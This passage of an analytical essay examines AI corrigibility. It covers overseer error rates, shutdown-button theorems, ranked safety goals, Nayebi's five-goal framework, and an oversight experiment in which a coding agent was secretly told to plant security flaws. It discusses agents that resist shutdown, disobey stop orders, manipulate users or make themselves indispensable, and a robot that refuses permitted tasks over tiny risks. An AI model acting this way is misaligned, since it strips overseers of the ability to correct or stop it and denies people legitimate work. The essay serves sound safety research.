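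A designer who expects nearly all such reports to be errors therefore has a good ordinary reason to make the system ignore them, but one who expects a tenth of them to be accurate does not. For a system that runs a city's grid, the report would usually be accurate, so the rule is a poor fit. Critch and Krueger propose experiments to find the right balance between deference and autonomy when a system may be mis-specified, and such experiments would have to estimate a figure like f.

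The operator can remove some of the danger without changing the system's beliefs. The grid example depends on one person's decision, so the operator could require two people to sign a shutdown order. The operator could also prepare for the shutdown. Benavoli and colleagues compare this to an autopilot, which people can switch off safely because a qualified pilot is there to take over.

The designer could also make exceptions for listed functions, such as a hospital's power supply. For these, the first level would assign an ordinary probability to an order being mistaken, and the system would weigh the stakes. The exceptions would depend on the system correctly recognizing when they apply, so a system that wrongly believed it was powering a hospital could disobey a sound order.

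### How often two acts tie

A learned model's estimates for two acts will almost never be exactly equal at the first level, so in practice a system might never use the later levels.

Estimation error can't rank one act above another when both lead to the same outcome at the first level, as saving and discarding the work do. But a real backup takes time or storage, and that small difference is enough to break the tie.

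The natural repair is to treat small differences as ties. Suppose the system ignores first-level differences of up to 0.001.

| Act | First level | Second level |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 9.9994 | 3 |
| C | 9.9988 | 6 |

A and B count as tied at the first level, so B wins at the second. B and C also count as tied at the first level, so C wins at the second. But A and C differ by 0.0012, which is too much to count as a tie, so A wins at the first level. The system prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, and therefore has no consistent ranking.

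The system could instead keep every act whose first-level value is within 0.001 of the best and choose among those at the second level. It would choose B from all three acts, but if someone then removed A, which it hadn't chosen, it would switch to C. Rounding the first-level values would give a consistent ranking, but two nearly equal acts could still round to different values. A designer can choose which of these faults to accept, and for backups any of them is probably better than losing the work to save a second.

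Ties are more common in games. *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1991) applies levels to equilibria in which players randomise. A player who randomises between two acts must be indifferent between them at the first level, or she would choose the better one. The later levels determine whether she stays indifferent. The paper proves that in two-player games, if each player's levels together include all of the opponent's moves, the resulting equilibria are exactly the perfect equilibria, which are those that survive some small chance of every mistake.

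They also contrast this with sequential equilibrium, in which players use their later beliefs only after something contradicts the earlier ones. A system built that way would have a plan for a stop order it had thought impossible, even if ties never occurred, but it would have no reason to prepare a backup before the order came.

### Error rates that are only small

No real overseer errs infinitely rarely, but for any finite set of options, small enough ordinary probabilities can replace the levels. Blume and colleagues also prove this in their paper on equilibria.

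The case of two acts and two levels shows how small they have to be. Suppose one act is better by |Δ₁| at the first level and the other is better by |Δ₂| at the second. Give the second level an ordinary probability r and the first level the rest. The act that wins at the first level still has the higher expected utility when (1 − r)|Δ₁| > r|Δ₂|, or

r < |Δ₁| / (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂|).

The general proof uses a cruder version of this inequality, which replaces the difference at the later levels with the worst difference in any single state. If both levels favour the same act, or the first level ties, any r between zero and one gives the same choice as the levels. For a longer menu with two levels, it is enough for r to satisfy the smallest bound over all pairs of acts.

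For the stop order, the two differences are 10 and 999,994, so the bound equals the threshold at which an ordinary maximiser begins to disobey. The approximation therefore works only when an ordinary maximiser would defer anyway.

This answers only part of the objection. Treating a small error rate as infinitesimal does no harm when the overseer is accurate enough for the stakes. When she isn't, using the levels leads to a different act than using the true error rate, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer the levels. A designer who still uses them needs another reason, such as distrust of the system's estimate of the stakes.

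### What a flawless record can show

Another difficulty is that no amount of data can show that an error rate is infinitesimal. Suppose an overseer has given n independent orders without a mistake. If her error rate were q, the chance of this record would be (1 − q)ⁿ, which is about 5% when q is 3/n. At the usual 95% confidence level, 1,000 flawless orders therefore rule out only rates above about 0.3%. Ruling out rates above one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 flawless orders.

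Even a record that long can't distinguish an infinitesimal rate from a sufficiently small ordinary one, because both rates make such a record almost certain. A single mistake, however, is decisive evidence for an ordinary rate. If the system gave both possibilities ordinary probabilities, it would abandon the infinitesimal rate after the first mistake it learned about.

The stakes would matter even before that. Suppose the system is 99% sure that the overseer's error rate is infinitesimal but thinks there is a 1% chance that she errs once in 100 decisions. It then puts her overall chance of error at about one in 10,000, ten times the threshold for disobeying when a million is at stake. To guarantee deference at any stakes, the designer has to prevent the system from learning how often its overseer errs.

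The approximation result reduces the evidence a designer needs. If she knows the menu in advance, she only has to show that the error rate is below the bound. When obeying a right order gains 10 and obeying a mistaken one loses 1,000, the bound is about 1%, and about 300 orders without a mistake would be enough. Someone would still have to check that none of them was mistaken, which may be hard when the system stopped and nobody saw what would have happened if it had continued.

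### How accurate overseers are

Measured error rates are far from these bounds. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) recruited 475 people online to check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Their test set had 1,918 sentences, which more careful raters had already labelled as accurate or inaccurate. In this first experiment, the participants could search the web but had no AI assistance.

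An AI rater with a search engine was more accurate overall than the people, but less accurate on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. The researchers therefore also tried giving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI. An ordinary maximiser disobeys when the loss from obeying a mistaken order is large enough relative to the gain from obeying a right one. The last column of the table gives the ratio of loss to gain above which it disobeys, using the measured accuracy as the probability that a given order is right.

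| Who judged | Accuracy | Largest ratio of loss to gain |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% | 3.0 |
| Majority vote of people | 80.6% | 4.2 |
| AI rater | 87.7% | 7.1 |
| AI rater, with people on low-confidence sentences | 89.3% | 8.3 |
| The same, with people shown the evidence the AI had found | 91.3% | 10.5 |

This ratio is about 100,000 in the stop order. Even the best arrangement falls short by a factor of nearly 10,000, so treating its error rate as infinitesimal would be a very poor approximation at those stakes.

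Fact-checking differs from stopping an AI system, and the participants had no special training in it. Experienced operators might do much better. But the last column is probably too favorable, because it is correct only if good and bad acts are equally common and the overseer errs equally often on both. If only 1% of a system's plans are bad and a person misjudges 24.9% of plans of either kind, about 97% of their stop orders will be mistaken.

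The low-confidence sentences give a better argument for deferring, because the majority vote of unaided people was right on 71.3% of them and the AI on only 60.5%. With equal stakes, even an ordinary maximiser would defer on those sentences, since it errs more often than the people do. It could decide this from the measured rates, without infinitesimals.

Those rates can change, however, so a system that relied on a measured error rate would need to keep measuring it. Jain and colleagues found that showing people the AI's verdicts and confidence led them to rely on it too much, while showing them only the search results and quoted evidence did not. As people improved with practice, even the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of assistance made them less accurate.

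### Adjusting caution to the record

A changing record can determine how much weight the overseers get. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) proposes a method that needs no prior estimate of the overseers' error rates. At each step, an AI agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility U. One action is a cautious baseline, such as doing nothing or asking a person. Several overseers, which may be weaker AI models, then score every action.

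The penalty for an action is the sum of the differences between each overseer's score for it and for the baseline. The method chooses the action with the highest value of

U − λ × penalty,

where λ sets how cautious it is. After each action it learns the loss, a number between 0 and 1 for how bad the result was, and adds η × (loss − α) to λ. Here α is the average loss that the designer will tolerate, and η is the size of the adjustments. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.3, a full violation raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.015, so one violation takes 19 harmless actions to undo.

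The guarantee follows from adding up these adjustments. Let λ* be a value at which the method always chooses the baseline. The baseline is assumed to cause no loss, so λ can't keep rising once it has reached λ*, and it never exceeds λ* + η. If λ starts at λ₀, the average loss over n steps is therefore at most

α + [(λ* − λ₀)/η + 1] / n.

This holds for any sequence of situations, even one an adversary chose. It requires finitely many situations and actions, and a positive penalty for every action other than the baseline. Overman and Bayati also show that a bounded delay in learning about losses adds an amount that shrinks as n grows.

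Their main experiment used 300 real software problems from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. A coding agent based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each problem, with varying effort. Half the time, on average, the researchers secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. The least thorough patch was the baseline and never had a planted flaw. The overseers were ten calls to a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each of which saw the patch and four random files from the project.

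| Method | Patches with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets, but at a target of 5% it solved only about half as many problems as the agent without oversight, and only 2.3 percentage points more than the baseline alone. When the researchers raised the share of sabotaged patches from 20% to 80% partway through a further test, the method stayed within about two percentage points of its target, while a majority vote with an adjustable threshold went far above it.

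The loss of reward was smaller in a text adventure game from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which records ethical violations such as theft and deception. With a target violation rate of 15%, the actual rate fell from 21.5% to 12.7%, and the average reward rose from 54.0 to 55.5. With a target of 5%, the violation rate fell to 6.2% and the reward to 39.5. Overman and Bayati attribute the failure to reach 5% to the short runs of 100 steps each.

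The method's advantage over an infinitesimal error rate is that it responds to what happens. If the overseers prove unreliable at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, λ rises until it compensates. But this requires someone to find out which actions were harmful. The researchers knew where they had planted the flaws, whereas an organisation using such an agent might discover a flaw months later or never.

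High stakes also weaken the guarantee. In the coding experiment, utilities ran from 0 to 1. Suppose an agent could report that an action was worth 1,000,000 more than the baseline, and the overseers' penalty for it was 1. λ would then have to reach 1,000,000 for the method to reject the action. If λ started at zero and η was 0.3, the bound would permit more than three million violations beyond the target rate. A designer can prevent this by capping the utilities, which again means deciding in advance how much the system's claims may count.

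Overman and Bayati say that the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, because it controls a long-run rate and adjusts only after a loss. Its assumption that the baseline is harmless is also a serious limitation for stop orders. If the baseline is to shut down, the method counts every shutdown as a loss of zero. That may be reasonable for a coding agent, but if shutting down the city's grid caused a blackout, the method would still record no loss and would then become slightly less cautious.

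## Giving deference priority among the system's goals

A designer can put a system's goals in a strict order by giving it a lexicographic utility, which is an ordered list of utility functions. The system compares acts by their expected value for the first goal, using one ordinary probability distribution, and considers a lower goal only when acts tie on all the higher ones. A lexicographic probability system instead arranges beliefs in levels. It has one utility function and several distributions, so it ranks states rather than goals.

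The two can lead to different actions. Suppose a system has a plan that may be good or harmful. It can ask the overseer first, which takes a little time, or act at once.

| | The plan is good | The plan is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Ask first | 9 | 0 |
| Act at once | 10 | −1,000 |

If the system's first level of belief is that the plan is good, it acts at once, because 10 is more than 9. If the system instead has ordinary beliefs, with deference as its first goal and the table's payoffs as its second, it asks, because asking satisfies the first goal in both states, whatever the payoffs are.

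### Why a useful system cares about the button

In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley published two theorems about agents that have a shutdown button. In Thorstad's description, an agent can press its own button, leave it alone, or prevent anyone from pressing it. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available, that it prefers higher chances of better prospects, and that it plans by working backwards from its last choice. Such an agent chooses among the three options according to how much it likes the prospects each leads to.

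The first theorem, as Benavoli and colleagues summarise it, is that an agent that prefers its button to stay unpressed will try to prevent it from being pressed, and an agent that prefers it to be pressed will try to make that happen. The second is that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

Suppose that running is worth 10 to an agent and being shut down is worth 4, and that someone will press the shutdown button half the time if the agent doesn't interfere. The agent's expected value is 7 if it doesn't interfere, 4 if it presses the button itself, and 10 if it prevents anyone from pressing it, so it prevents the press. If shutdown is worth 12, the agent does best by pressing the button itself. It is indifferent only if shutdown is worth exactly 10, and a new tool that made running worth 10.1 would end that indifference.

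An agent that looks further ahead may also accept a loss now to gain control of its shutdown button later. Some current models have resisted shutdown in tests, but this doesn't establish that they have the kind of stable preferences the theorems assume.

### A bonus for complying

Benavoli and colleagues study a simpler choice. The overseer has given a command, either "shut down" or "stay on". The system chooses whether to shut down and also chooses an act for its task. They set three requirements:

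- If the command is "shut down", the system never stays on.
- If the command is "stay on", the system never shuts down.
- Its preferences about tasks don't depend on whether it shuts down, and its preferences about shutdown don't depend on the task.

By a standard theorem, the third requirement makes the utility additive, so the system adds the value of shutting down or staying on to the value of the task. Let s be the value of shutting down, r the value of staying on, and d the largest difference in value between two task acts. The first requirement holds for every task only if s > r + d, and the second only if r > s + d. Together they imply s > s + 2d, which is impossible because d can't be negative.

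The contradiction disappears if the value of shutting down depends on the command. The designer can give the system a bonus for obeying the overseer. If task acts are worth between 0 and 10, a bonus of 11 is enough, because the worst way of complying scores 11 and the best way of disobeying scores 10. A finite bonus therefore works when the designer can limit how much the system might gain by disobeying.

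That limit rises with the number of tasks. Two tasks can be worth 20 together, so a bonus of 11 no longer secures compliance. An infinite bonus would always be large enough, but the system could then no longer tell a good task act from a poor one, because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 8. Benavoli and colleagues therefore rank the goals instead of adding them. Compliance comes first and the total value of the tasks second, however many tasks there are.

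They call the list equivalent to the bonus, which is true only when the results are certain. Suppose one way of stopping always works but loses 10 units of task value, while another keeps that value but has a 1% chance of failing to stop the system. With a bonus of 11, the safe way scores 11 and the risky way scores 0.99 × 11 + 10 = 20.89, so the system chooses the risky way. With the list, it chooses the safe way. The bonus keeps the system from disobeying outright but lets it accept a small chance of disobedience in return for task value.

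A system might not learn this arrangement from examples of human preferences. If the data leave out the command, the system learns to prefer whichever was more common, shutting down or staying on, and pursues it regardless of what the overseer says. Even if the data include the command, a system trained on too few examples can comply on some tasks but not on others. Benavoli and colleagues recommend building in the top layer and learning only the task values, but leave the implementation to future work.

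Their model also takes the command as given. If the system could influence what the overseer says, it would score equally well on compliance by following any command, so task value would determine which command it preferred. If it expected to get more done by staying on, it would try to keep her from saying "shut down", which is the behaviour in Thornley's first theorem. Putting compliance first doesn't prevent this unless another high-priority goal protects the overseer's access to the switch.

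### Five goals and their weights

Nayebi includes such a goal in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. He aims to meet five criteria for corrigibility, or openness to correction, that Nate Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. These require the system to shut down when asked, not stop people from pressing its shutdown button, not seek to press the button itself, create only successors that also accept shutdown, and otherwise pursue its task. Nayebi's system has five goals, in this order.

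| Goal | Score |
|---|---|
| 1. Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off |
| 2. Switch access | Zero, minus any change in the chance that the switch works, compared with doing nothing |
| 3. Truthfulness | +1 if everything the system tells the overseer is true, −1 otherwise |
| 4. Low impact | Zero, minus the average change in a chosen set of other measures, compared with doing nothing |
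| 5. The task | The ordinary value of the outcome, between −B and B |

Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic, but the system actually adds up the five scores with weights α₁ to α₅, from largest to smallest. The gaps between the weights are supposed to make the sum behave like a strict order:

- α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₄ > (2B/|c|)α₅

Here |c| is the smallest nonzero impact penalty. The first condition compares what the system gains by waiting with the most it could lose on lower-priority goals. Waiting instead of acting raises the deference score by 2. Truthfulness could fall by 2, low impact by 1 and the task by 2B, so 2α₁ must exceed 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅, and dividing by two gives the condition. The other two conditions come from the same comparison for a lie and for the smallest nonzero impact.

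If B is 10 and |c| is 0.1, weights of 1,000, 600, 500, 400 and 1 are enough. The system then loses 2,000 on its first goal if it acts without approval, and can gain at most 1,420 on the lower goals.

These conditions work only because every score has a limit. If the task could be worth a million, the system would give up the 2,000 and act without approval. The bonus for complying has the same problem. Capping the task's value solves it, but makes the system indifferent between outcomes above the cap.

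The conditions also don't put switch access strictly above truthfulness. With these weights, losing the switch lowers utility by at most 600 and telling a lie lowers it by 1,000, so a system forced to choose would give up the switch rather than lie. This problem doesn't arise in Nayebi's proof because the system there can satisfy both goals at once.

### What the theorems guarantee

The single-round theorem covers a version of Garber and colleagues' partially observable off-switch game in which the system can also send messages. Nayebi proves that the best policy always waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and incurs no impact penalty. Within those constraints, it does the task as well as possible.

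The result holds however often the overseer errs and whatever each side can see, because the system earns its largest reward for the act of waiting, and her judgement doesn't affect that reward. In the file-deletion game, Nayebi's system would always ask. Unless it could also tell her which code it had, it would lose the extra value of asking only about modern code. The guarantee of no impact penalty is more demanding, because most useful acts change something, and the designer would have to choose measures that those acts don't change.

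A real system would have to learn its scores and would plan imperfectly. For a single round, Nayebi bounds the probability that it acts without approval, lies or has an impact penalty by

(planning error + 4 × scoring error) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃).

Each Δ is the system's smallest net loss from one of these violations, after any gains on lower-priority goals. With the weights above, the Δs are 580, 580 and 20, so the second factor is about 0.053. Weighting turns an error of 0.001 in the deference score into an error of 1, which alone puts the bound at about 21%.

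The scoring error here is the largest error in any situation. The abstract calls it a mean-squared error, which is a much weaker requirement. A score that is accurate on average may be badly wrong in the rare situation where the system considers disabling its switch.

The multi-step theorem covers T rounds, in which the system discounts a score one round ahead by a factor γ, two rounds ahead by γ², and so on. Successors inherit all five goals. The probability of any violation is now at most

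ε × C × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹),

where ε is the planning error plus 4/(1 − γ) times the scoring error. C is the sum of 1/(Δ − ε₀) over the three margins, and ε₀ allows for what later rounds could be worth. The bound rises in proportion to the errors but exponentially with the number of rounds. With γ at 0.05, the final factor exceeds 500 billion after only ten rounds.

The theorem also requires every margin to exceed ε₀, which is 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest score possible in one round. The smallest margin is below α₄ and the largest score is above 4α₄, so the requirement can hold only if γ is less than 1/9. With the weights in the example, γ would have to be below about 0.004. Designers who want a system to plan ahead normally set γ close to 1.

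A simple case shows why the theorem needs a limit like this. Suppose the overseer would switch the system off if it asked for approval this round, but not in any later round, and that a system that is off earns nothing for waiting. Asking now earns α₁ once. Acting without approval loses α₁ now but lets the system earn α₁ in every later round, for a discounted total of γα₁/(1 − γ) over a long future. On the deference score alone, the system does better to bypass her when γ is above two thirds, because staying on lets it keep collecting the reward for deferring.

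Two other guarantees in the theorem are weak. Nayebi measures gradual loss of control on a scale from 0 to 1. If there are no violations, the chance that this measure ever passes λ in T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/2T), which is 99.6% for a λ of 0.9 and 100 rounds. The second guarantee, that the overseer benefits overall, requires the expected task value to be at least B even in the worst safe case. B is also the most the task can be worth, so the expected value must be exactly B, and the formula then permits no error.

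In an earlier version of the paper, Nayebi (2025) called the work the first implementable framework for corrigibility and suggested a way to measure each goal, such as testing factual accuracy to measure truthfulness. In the version published in February 2026, Nayebi instead claims a complete formal solution and warns that it isn't ready to use on current language models. The later description is fairer, although the limits on γ make the formal solution much less complete for many rounds than for one.

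### When obedience benefits the overseer

A system can defer perfectly and still do harm if the overseer approves the wrong things. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to the overseer are logically independent, and takes the conditions that connect them from *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023).

In Carey and Everitt's model, the system acts, the human decides whether to request shutdown, and the system then decides how to respond. One of their examples is a chatbot rewarded for keeping a person talking. It might manipulate her into not asking it to stop, or it might open a new chat window after she does. They define three conditions:

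- Obedience: the system shuts down whenever she requests it, even in situations where she normally wouldn't.
- Vigilance: she requests shutdown whenever, given what she can see, letting the system continue has a lower expected utility than shutting it down.
- Caution: shutting the system down has an expected utility of at least zero, where zero is a neutral outcome.

A policy is shutdown instructable if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the human is vigilant. Carey and Everitt prove that such a policy has an expected utility of at least zero for the human. When continuing would be worse than stopping, the vigilant human requests shutdown and the obedient system stops. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The policy therefore does at least as well as one that always shuts down, and because the policy is cautious, always shutting down has an expected utility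 of at least zero.

Caution here is a property of a system's policy, not its beliefs, and is unrelated to the caution that game theorists require of players. Suppose two systems with identical beliefs about their overseer each run a city's grid, but one keeps the manual controls staffed and the other dismantles them. Only the first can shut down without causing a blackout. Carey and Everitt include caution as a condition because a system could otherwise avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, which would give even a vigilant human good reason not to stop it.

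A vigilant human may request shutdown unnecessarily, and the guarantee still holds. If continuing is equally likely to be worth 10 or −30 and stopping is worth 0, a perfect overseer averages 5, one who always stops the system gets 0, and one who never stops it averages −10. An overseer whose only errors are needless stop orders is therefore safe to obey, provided that shutdown itself is harmless. Nayebi's single-round theorem on benefit also assumes a vigilant overseer, so although his system defers to anyone, it benefits only someone who reliably stops harmful plans.

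Carey and Everitt contrast shutdown instructability with shutdown alignment. A shutdown-aligned system stops whenever continuing would be worse for the human than stopping, given what she can see, whether or not she asks. Combined with caution, this also guarantees her an expected utility of at least zero. Every shutdown-instructable policy is shutdown aligned, but some shutdown-aligned policies are not shutdown instructable. For example, the chatbot might manipulate the user's request, work out from it what she really wants, and then do the opposite of what she asked. That policy is shutdown aligned, but if she came to care only about being obeyed, it would be worth −1 to her, while shutting the chatbot down would be worth 0.

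The converse nearly holds under four conditions. The system must not shut down in every case, its decision must reliably determine whether it shuts down, it must be cautious, and it must remain uncertain, meaning that it always assigns some probability to stopping being better when the overseer requests shutdown or isn't vigilant. An aligned system then obeys in every situation that actually arises, though perhaps not in others.

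Carey and Everitt also prove that obedience and vigilance are together equivalent to non-obstruction. A policy is non-obstructive if it would still do at least as well as shutdown if the human's values changed and her requests changed with them. The result covers all changes that don't make her less vigilant. This is a reason to prefer an obedient system to one that merely guesses correctly, because the obedient one still serves her if she changes her mind.

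These conditions are hard to put into a program. Vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function, and a designer who knew that function could just build the system to maximise it. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as AI advisers who debate the merits of a plan and penalties for irreversible effects, but expect some existing methods to fall short because vigilance must hold with probability one. Their definition also permits manipulation that comes with enough benefit. For example, a system could cure cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power.

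The proposed algorithm maximises reward among the policies that meet all three conditions. This resembles maximising a lexicographic utility that ranks these conditions first. But if no policy is certain to meet them, the algorithm selects nothing, whereas maximising a lexicographic utility would still select the policy that came closest.

### A slight chance of affecting the top goal

That ability to rank imperfect policies is also the main weakness of strict priority. The system considers a lower goal only to break ties on the higher ones. When outcomes are uncertain, exact ties are rare, as they are for levels of belief, so the lower goals may never affect its choice. Suppose one plan finishes the work and leaves a 99.9999% chance that the system can obey a later stop order, while another finishes nothing but raises that chance to 99.99991%. A system that puts the chance of compliance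 strictly first chooses the second plan, and it may keep testing its switch as long as another test might raise the chance further.

Benavoli and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot asked to take the car and fetch a coffee. Driving always carries some chance of killing somebody, so a robot that puts "do not kill" above its instructions may refuse to go. The researchers reply that an instruction to shut down is much clearer and its consequences are easier to prepare for. This answers the worry about what the instruction means, but it does less to solve the problem of small probabilities, because a shutdown mechanism can also fail, and different actions will make failure slightly more or less likely.

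In a public discussion of Nayebi's work, a reader objected that a system maximising the expected values of its goals in strict order of priority would in practice consider only the first goal, unless it could predict everything relevant to that goal with certainty. Nayebi replied that his safety goals are each assessed one step at a time, so the system satisfies deference in each round just by waiting, and only the task requires it to look far ahead. The reader accepted this for the formal model, but thought it would be hard to build a real AI system that was short-sighted about its safety goals in the way the model requires.

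Nayebi's reply works well for deference, because waiting is an act the system can choose with certainty, but less well for the other goals. A message about the world might be false, whereas a system that says nothing counts as fully truthful. If truthfulness came strictly first, the system would never tell the overseer anything it wasn't sure of, even if she needed to know. Nayebi's finite weights soften this. With the weights above, the system loses 1,000q on average by sending a message with a chance q of being false, and it can gain at most 20 from the task, so it could still send a useful message if q were below 2%. But a system that trades truthfulness against its task no longer gives truthfulness strict priority.

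The same problem arises when an impact penalty is too small for the weights to keep it ahead of the task. Nayebi offers two remedies. One rounds every penalty up to the next multiple of a fixed size, so that even the slightest expected impact outweighs the task. The other ignores penalties below a threshold, which lets the system do its work but can leave many small harms uncounted.

A designer could also combine ranked goals with ranked beliefs. Suppose the robot's first level of belief leaves out fatal accidents and its second includes them. If the robot compares its options on all its goals at the first level before moving to the second, driving and staying at home tie on "do not kill", so it drives to fetch the coffee. If it compares them on its top goal at every level of belief before considering lower goals, it stays at home. The first method solves the coffee problem but is too permissive,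 because the robot would also choose a reckless route that saved a few seconds.

### Where preventing catastrophe belongs

In the same discussion, another reader proposed adding "don't kill all the humans" to Nayebi's core goals, since dead people can't correct anything. Nayebi answered that it could be one of the measures under low impact, the fourth goal. The reader thought this was too far down the list and suggested the first or second goal, because deference and an off switch are pointless if nobody is left. Nayebi agreed that it could go under the second, but said the fourth was enough because killing everyone would destroy so many future options at once that the system would always reject it.

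He is right when the system has some harmless plan to propose. It can then defer, keep the switch working, tell the truth and avoid catastrophe, so the order of these goals makes no difference. The order matters when the goals conflict. For example, if only a lie could prevent a catastrophe, a system with the example weights would lose 1,000 by lying and at most 400 by letting the catastrophe happen, so it wouldn't lie. Ranking the avoidance of catastrophe second would raise the 400 only to 600, so the system still wouldn't lie.

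The conflict between deference and preventing catastrophe is harder to resolve. Suppose the overseer mistakenly orders a shutdown that would itself cause a catastrophe. The system would obey if deference came first and disobey if preventing catastrophe came strictly first. But in the second case it would also disobey any sound order that it thought even slightly more likely to end in catastrophe than carrying on. Benavoli and colleagues would put "comply with shutdown" and "do not kill" together at the top of their hierarchy, which leaves open what the system should do when it can't satisfy both.

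Carey and Everitt's caution condition is meant to keep the system out of that position by making shutdown safe in advance. But it requires only that the average value of shutdown be at least zero. A system could satisfy it even if one shutdown in a thousand were catastrophic, as long as the other 999 made up for it.
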